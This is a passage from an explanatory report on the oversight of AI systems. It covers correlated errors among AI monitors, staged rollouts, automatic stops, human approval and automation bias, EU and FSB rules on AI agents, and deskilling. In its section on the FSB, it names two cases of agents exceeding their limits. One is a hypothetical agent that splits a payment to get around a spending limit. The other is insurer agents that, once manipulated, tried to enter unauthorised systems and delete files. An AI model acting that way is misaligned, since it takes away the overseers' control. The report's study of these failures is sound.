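Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models from three companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. That low overlap would be useful in a monitor, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. At 10,000 bookings an hour, that error rate would produce thousands of false alarms.

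Adding monitors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the questions, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion.

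The 10% miss rate in the example may also be too low. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. A review by the model that had written the pieces and a review by a different model together missed 43.3% of the errors, compared with 57.3% for two reviews by the original model. This is weak evidence for mixing models, because Song could not verify some of the records, and two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

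A firm should therefore use fixed rules for everything that rules can test and an AI monitor from a different model family for the rest. It should also test the monitor on the scheduler's past errors, since planted errors may be easier to catch. If both models approve a wrong route, a truck's GPS position or a warehouse receipt can still reveal the misrouted container.

### How a monitor stopped 8.5 million computers

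A monitor that can block everything can also bring the whole system down by mistake. The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent Falcon on Windows machines a routine update to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that Falcon expected 20 input fields but the update provided 21. Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows too.

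Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was disproportionately large because some of those machines were at airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected only the machines that had not yet received it. The others crashed again whenever they restarted, often before they could download a correction. In many cases someone had to go to the machine, start it in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

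CrowdStrike had tested the update, but the tests missed the error. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the program that validates updates before release also worked with 21 inputs, so it did not detect the mismatch. Earlier tests had used a wildcard, a setting that accepts any value, for the 21st input, so none of them made Falcon read it.

After the outage, CrowdStrike added a check for such mismatches to its validator and hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. It also promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive. Microsoft later added a feature that can repair some Windows machines remotely when they fail to start.

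A freight firm has to decide what happens when its monitor goes down. Suppose the monitor is down 1% of the time, independently of the scheduler. If every assignment needs the monitor's approval, the service's downtime rises from 1% to about 2%, and about 867,000 more assignments a year have to wait. If assignments go through unchecked instead, the firm has roughly 2,900 more errors a year, because the monitor normally catches 33 an hour. For most cargo, letting assignments through is probably better. The firm could still hold the few that would do serious harm if wrong, such as those for explosives or vaccines.

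### Staged updates and separate compartments

A staged update goes to a small group of machines first, and to the rest only if it works there. CrowdStrike instead sent its update to every eligible Windows machine that was online. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and engineers could have stopped the release within minutes.

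An update to an AI model can take much longer to test because its failures may be silent. Suppose a new version of the freight scheduler doubles the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, and the firm first gives it 1% of bookings, or 100 an hour. The firm needs to check roughly 2,400 bookings to have about a 90% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes 24 hours, plus the time needed to find out which containers went to the wrong place. The faulty version causes about 12 extra errors in those 24 hours, compared with 1,200 if it had handled every booking.

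The first group also needs the right mix of work. A week of gravel shipments would reveal little about how the new version handles fish. Some problems appear only when everyone has the update. A new shortcut saves time when 1% of trucks take it but causes a traffic jam when all of them do. The firm should simulate full use before release and watch for these problems at each later stage.

Customers can stage a model update only if the provider lets them choose between versions and keeps the old one running during the rollout. They need to stage updates to the monitor too, and should avoid updating it on the same day as the scheduler, because a fault in one could then hide a fault in the other.

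Staging limits the damage from updates, and separate compartments can also limit the damage from bad inputs and hijackings, which can happen at any time. The scheduler's owner could divide its 200 customers into ten groups of 20, each with its own copy of the software, its own records and its own login system. A booking that crashed one copy would then stop 20 firms instead of 200, provided the system did not pass the same booking on to another copy.

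Compartments don't reduce average downtime. If each compartment's copy is down 1% of the time, an average of two firms out of 200 are down at any moment, whether there is one compartment or ten. With ten independent compartments, at least one is down nearly 10% of the time, but all 200 firms are almost never down together. This is usually better for an economy, because working firms can help the others.

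Differences between systems can also limit how far a failure reaches. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

### Knight Capital and the case for automatic stops

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, also tried to stage an update. In July 2012 it installed new trading software on a few of its eight servers at a time, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once activated this function.

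When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the signal activated the old function on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted shares already traded and had not retested the old function. The server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

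Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits they were supposed to enforce and could not stop any orders. The account that collected the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to its trading system. If the total position of about $6.65 billion had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed the limit in about a second.

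An automatic stop is a rule that halts a system when a measured quantity passes a limit, without waiting for a person. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A simple program could have made that comparison, which is much like checking that freight stock balances, without identifying why the orders were wrong. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

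While the losses grew, Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function was still on those servers, so they began to send unwanted orders too. A company that stages its updates should also test rolling them back, because the previous version may no longer be safe to use. Disconnecting from the market would have been a better first step, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

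### When people rush to act before a stop

Stock exchanges can also stop the whole market. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. These circuit breakers give investors time to find out what is happening and decide whether prices have fallen too far. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that they had worked as intended.

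But people who know about a limit may change their behaviour as it approaches. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell at once to avoid being stuck with shares, and such sales push prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016, with a pause at a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that day. Investors also had other reasons to sell, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the rush to sell before a halt. But anyone who still held shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly, because the second limit was only two percentage points below the first.

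The same could happen in freight. If shippers knew that the scheduler would stop taking bookings for a port once 5,000 containers were waiting, many would book early when the queue reached 4,500 and so trigger the stop. The scheduler's owner could reduce this risk by gradually slowing low-priority bookings from 3,000 containers and reserving some space for urgent cargo such as medicines, whose shippers would then have no reason to rush.

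### When "off" is not a safe state

Knight could have disconnected from the market and left its customers to trade through other brokers. But stopping is dangerous when a system provides things people need continuously, such as food, power and medical supplies. If the scheduler stops, even for a good reason, a hospital could run out of insulin.

The pendulum that Nesti and colleagues used is a small example of the same problem. If the monitor had switched off the motor, the pole would have fallen, so the simple controller had to keep balancing it. An automatic stop for an essential service likewise needs a simpler, reduced mode that keeps the most important functions running. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, Simplex does not require the safe controller to do everything the advanced one can. Power grids already have a reduced mode.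 When demand exceeds supply by too much, automatic relays cut off some customers to prevent a blackout for everyone.

For the freight scheduler, the reduced mode could run fixed routes and carry the most urgent cargo first. Suppose it can handle 6,000 of the 10,000 bookings that arrive each hour. After ten hours, 40,000 bookings are waiting. If the full scheduler can then handle 11,000 an hour, it needs another 40 hours to clear them, so a ten-hour stop causes delays for about two days. The firm can shorten the recovery by keeping more spare capacity, and it should account for these delays when it sets the limit for the automatic stop.

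The firm also needs a rule for restarting the scheduler. If it restarted as soon as its error rate fell below the limit, it might soon stop again, and trucks would receive new routes each time. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The firm could set a lower limit for restarting than for stopping, for example by stopping the scheduler at 100 errors an hour and restarting it only after several hours below 60.

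The reduced mode must also work without whatever has failed, so each depot should keep the list of fixed routes on its own computer, with a printed copy in case the power fails.

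## Human approval of AI decisions

A firm can require a person to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect, a design called human in the loop. A dispatcher may have information that the freight scheduler and its monitor lack, such as dockers' plans to strike at one port tomorrow. But people also approve decisions they have hardly looked at, which adds delay without protection.

### What makes an approval a real check

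An approver needs time to look at the case, information that does not come from the system under review, the skill to judge, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Suppose an AI scheduler proposes sending insulin through a certain port and reports to the dispatcher, who must approve the route, that the port is open. If the scheduler's data feed is wrong, her screen is wrong too, so she needs the port's own notices or someone there to call. She also has to know how long the insulin can be delayed. If the firm ranks dispatchers by containers moved per hour, or requires a written explanation for refusals but not approvals, she will soon learn to approve routes by default.

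The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, similarly treats oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. This standard appears in the June draft of its guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft also recommends that firms have systems monitored by staff who did not build them, and that they reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

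An approval can fail this standard even when the approver is highly qualified. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had, over two months, signed off the rejection of more than 300,000 claims picked out by a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. The doctors had the skill to disagree with the program, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record.

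An AI decision that requires human approval waits until someone acts, whereas one that a person only supervises goes ahead unless that person intervenes. If a dispatcher must approve an assignment, for example, the container stays on the dock while she is at lunch. Too few approvers therefore cause delays, while too few supervisors let errors through. The Financial Stability Board suggests requiring approval for every decision when accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. Its example of supervision is a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts a person when a customer seems frustrated.

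Supervision also needs time between the decision and its effect. If the scheduler books a truck two hours before it leaves, a supervisor has two hours to notice a mistake and cancel, but she has almost no time if the truck is already at the gate.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

If each review took 30 seconds, about 83 people would have to work at once without a break to check the invented scheduler's 10,000 decisions an hour. The firm would need about 400 employees working 35 hours a week to keep those 83 desks staffed day and night, and more to cover holidays and illness.

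A monitor that selects doubtful cases can let one person do this review. The AI monitor in the earlier example raised 33 real alarms and about 100 false ones an hour, which would take one reviewer 67 minutes to check. Suppose its engineers cut the false alarms to 67 without losing any real ones. One reviewer could then check all 100 alarms in 50 minutes. If she rejects 60% of the errors she sees, she stops about 20 an hour and approves 13. The monitor misses another 17, so 30 of the scheduler's 50 errors go through.

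| Who reviews what (all figures invented) | Reviewers at work | Errors stopped per hour | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One person reviews the monitor's 100 alarms and rejects 60% of errors | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| People review everything and reject 60% of errors | 83 | 30 | 20 |
| People review everything and reject 20% of errors | 83 | 10 | 40 |

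Reviewing everything takes 82 more people and stops at most ten more errors an hour. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, that is about $330 for each extra error stopped. A misrouted container can easily cost more, so wages alone don't rule out full review. But the calculation holds only if people catch errors as reliably when one case in 200 is wrong as when one in three is. If the 83 reviewers caught fewer than 40% of the errors, they would stop fewer errors than one person working with the monitor would.

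People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching a picture is a different task from checking a shipment, but someone who has approved 199 good assignments in a row is probably also more likely to miss an error in the 200th.

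A single reviewer also has little spare time. If a faulty update raised the number of alarms to 1,000 an hour, she would receive more than eight hours of work every hour. The firm would then have to either hold unchecked assignments or let them through, as it would if its monitor went down. It could also have a long queue of alarms trigger an automatic stop.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

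The 60% figure is invented, and a real reviewer's figure depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received correct suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

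Doctors given correct AI suggestions averaged 84.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone.

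In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short training in how to use it. A newer model might solve that problem, but it would make persuasive mistakes on others.

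In both experiments, people used AI to help with their own work, which isn't quite the same as approving a finished decision. A reviewer whose only job is to find errors may be more suspicious, but she may also know less about the case because she didn't work through it herself.

Adding a person does not always improve on the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is presumably because people who are weaker at a task are also worse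 at recognising when to overrule a machine.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, but a later trial found a similar problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. The doctors with GPT-4 made too little use of good advice, unlike the doctors in Pakistan, who relied too much on bad advice. A freight reviewer can likewise do harm by rejecting correct assignments. If she rejected 10% of the 67 false alarms each hour, she would delay about seven good shipments.

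### Green's objection, and who gets the blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that requiring oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. The promise of oversight still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that would otherwise seem too inaccurate or unfair to use. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

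In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car in which she rarely had to intervene.

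The freight reviewer is in an even weaker position, because she can work conscientiously and still approve about 100 errors in an eight-hour shift. When one of them spoils a shipment of vaccines, the firm's records will show her name, even though 60% may be the best anyone could do.

As a remedy, Green would require the agency to show first that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review. His argument is therefore compatible with human approval wherever someone has tested it.

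### Designs that help reviewers

One option is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They still followed some of it, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

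Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with only 19 participants, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who had already committed to an answer agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial with 70 doctors, Everett and colleagues found average accuracy of 82% when the doctor judged first and 85% when the AI did, which was not a significant difference. Doctors who used traditional resources averaged 75%. Both AI groups also received a summary of where the doctor and the AI disagreed, which may have mattered more than the order. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, and an average over mostly correct advice can hide that benefit.

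Planning each doubtful shipment herself would also take the freight reviewer longer. If each one took two minutes, 100 alarms would take 200 minutes, so the firm would need at least four reviewers.

Another option is to plant known errors among the real cases. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and then telling the screener whether she caught them. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets failed, but brief practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. The volunteers continued to find targets when they became rare again, but they had also become readier to report a target, which usually means more false alarms.

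Planted errors also show whether a reviewer is checking. The Financial Stability Board advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. But if the scheduler is right 99.5% of the time, a careful reviewer who sees every decision will approve nearly all of them, so her approval rate reveals little. A test with planted errors can distinguish her from someone who never looks, if the test is large enough. If she catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 120 of 200, it is probably between 53% and 67%. The firm must remove the planted errors before they reach the trucks.

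Explaining an AI's predictions doesn't always help people catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 clinicians predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. The biased predictions cut diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. When clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was 64%, not a significant improvement.

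The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. In half of the trial, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other half, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and most low-risk scans went to one radiologist while the highest-risk ones went to two. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. They still looked at every scan but spent more of their time on the high-risk ones.

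For at least some tasks, these results contradict Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But a method that works for mammograms may fail for freight, so the firm should plant errors to test its own reviewers before it relies on them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

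For most systems, Article 14 requires only that a person be able to intervene. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two officers looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, which limits how many errors the second check catches.

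Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself, since 20 hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a well-designed screen and a stop button.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The freight scheduler would probably still be outside Article 14 then, because the Act's list concerns threats to people's safety and rights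 and doesn't mention cargo. It could come under the article if it also assigned jobs to drivers based on their individual behaviour.

### What the Financial Stability Board changed about AI agents

Banks have to decide which actions an AI agent may take without human approval. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents. More than half of those were still running pilots.

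In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. It proposed that one or two people approve payments above a certain value. It also suggested that firms could keep agents from accessing payment systems directly, and recommended that they record each agent's transactions and the tools and data it uses.

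Requiring human approval only for transactions above a set value is easy to program and audit, but it misses small transactions that are dangerous for other reasons. A $900 payment to an account created that day may deserve more attention than a $90,000 payment to a regular supplier. An agent with a $10,000 limit might also split a $50,000 payment into six parts because that is the quickest way to finish the task. A limit on the daily total would prevent this.

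The final version, published on 15 October 2026, puts more emphasis on risk. It calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A freight firm could apply this by requiring approval for explosives, vaccines and any delivery to a new address, whatever the cargo is worth. Both versions are voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that firms may adapt the practices to their size and risks.

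The Board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel rules to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports. It also warns that an agent's actions and abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

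The Board was right to drop the comparison between agents and employees. A manager gives a clerk more freedom after years of good work because the clerk will probably keep behaving the same way, but an agent's record may be a poor guide to its behavior after a software update. A clerk also usually understands why a spending limit exists, so he knows that splitting a payment to get around it would defeat its purpose. Some controls that firms use for staff still make sense for agents, such as giving each one its own identity and only the permissions it needs.

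Those permissions matter because an approver sees only what an agent submits. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An approval rule would not have stopped an agent that did not submit its action for approval, so the insurer also has to block access to those systems and files.

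### Which decisions approval can protect

Approval works best for decisions that are rare, slow, large and hard to reverse. Suppose the scheduler proposes sending a ship with 5,000 containers to a different port tomorrow. A specialist can spend an hour on the plan, call the port and ask the customers with urgent cargo what they need. If the firm faces 20 such decisions a day, three specialists can handle them. Their time costs far less than sending a ship to the wrong port.

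Approval usually costs more than it saves for small decisions that the firm can reverse. A gravel shipment can leave at once, and someone can check a sample of such shipments later. Small but irreversible decisions are harder. A misrouted box of insulin may spoil within a day, so the monitor should send doubtful cases like this to a person even when the cargo is cheap.

People can't usefully approve decisions that take effect within seconds. Knight Capital's unwanted position would have passed its limit in about a second, before anyone could have read a request for approval. People can instead approve the limits in advance and have a program enforce them.

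A firm can also get more from its reviewers by having them approve changes that affect many later decisions, such as a new version of the model, a higher spending limit, a restart after an automatic stop, or a new address on the list of valid warehouses. If an employee had to approve each new address and phoned the company that supposedly owned the building, one refusal could keep a thief's warehouse off the list and prevent thousands of thefts.

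Approving decisions one at a time gives little protection when the harm comes from their combined effect. A reviewer who sees truck assignments separately won't notice that too many trucks are heading for one gate. She needs a display of the expected traffic at each gate and the authority to limit it. When the AI scheduler is down, there is nothing to approve, and dispatchers have to make the assignments themselves, perhaps after years of only accepting or rejecting its proposals.

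## People as the backup when the system is gone

Dispatchers who make the assignments themselves are a manual fallback, meaning people who use simple tools to do the automated system's job after it is gone. They don't share the scheduler's software bugs, and they can work when every AI provider is down. But they can take over only if they notice the failure, know what the system was doing when it failed, have tools that work without it, and have enough trained colleagues. These conditions become less likely to hold the longer the system works well.

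On the day a firm installs the invented freight scheduler, its dispatchers could probably still do without it. They know where the trucks are because they sent them, and they have a booking program and a list of truckers' phone numbers. A few years later, nobody knows where the trucks are without checking the scheduler. The firm has cancelled the old booking program to save the licence fee, and many of the phone numbers are out of date. Dispatchers have also stopped checking assignments that have been right for months, so they are slower to notice a silent failure. If a tenth of them leave each year and their replacements have never booked a truck by hand, then after seven years fewer than half of the dispatchers will ever have booked one that way.

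### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators lose the skill to take over from automation, even in well-run plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, including taking over when something goes wrong. A fault often calls for unusual actions, so operators need more skill than on a normal day. But they have less than they used to, because the machine has been doing the work that kept them in practice.

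Bainbridge described how the loss shows in a factory. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may also overshoot, and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from her own correction. Classroom lessons don't help much, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only if they use it and see the results.

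An operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act before she has that picture. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens, so watching more closely doesn't solve the problem. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

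She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. The freight example shows why. If the scheduler is down 87.6 hours a year and five teams of dispatchers split the week's shifts, each team gets about 17.5 hours of real practice a year. If the firm adds an independent backup that cuts the downtime to 0.9 hours, each team gets only about 11 minutes, so the dispatchers become a weaker backup.

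The argument is strongest for a system that seldom fails and can't safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight. It is weaker for other systems because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a process that is cheap and simple to stop can shut itself down, and operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice.

### Do experts get worse when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with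 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent. The mix of patients also changed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives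 seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Two details make lost practice a doubtful explanation. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did hundreds of examinations without it, and even with it they moved the camera and searched the bowel themselves. Also, with AI they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the workload, had lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who grow used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it. Three of them later called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics, printed with a letter of the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

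A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase, the change from before AI to after it was close to zero.

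The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues also note that their doctors had stopped using AI by then, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. A temporary loss would matter less to a hospital that gives up AI permanently than to one whose AI fails suddenly, because doctors at the second hospital would have no time to readjust.

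Neither study tested people who had stopped doing the task. A dispatcher who has only clicked "accept" for five years has missed far more practice than these doctors did, so her skills may have faded more. But she has minutes for each decision and can look things up, which may matter more than speed or a trained eye.

### Learning a job with AI help

New employees may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which people need to do when the AI is wrong. The AI group was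 not significantly faster at the tasks.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and from 24% to 39% in the three where they relied on the AI for most of the thinking. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The experiment also covered a single session, so it can't show what happens over months in a job.

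Some experiments have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. Some of the benefit remained a week later. However, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated that result.

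These findings are compatible if AI helps people who use it to understand a task and harms those who use it to avoid the task. The cost of asking for help may affect how people use it. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. But weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not have caused all the difference.

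A firm can't tell from ordinary work which of its employees are learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output although only one has acquired the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly argues that the data AI companies collect record how people use their existing skills but little about whether they gain new ones. A freight firm would have to test its dispatchers with the scheduler off to learn whether they could do the job without it.

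### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over within seconds. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives the timing of events to the second.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The captain had left for his rest break minutes earlier. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within 11 seconds his colleague had noticed that the speed readings were wrong, and soon asked the co-pilot several times to descend. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began to sound continuously, meaning that the wings were close to losing lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot kept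 raising it.

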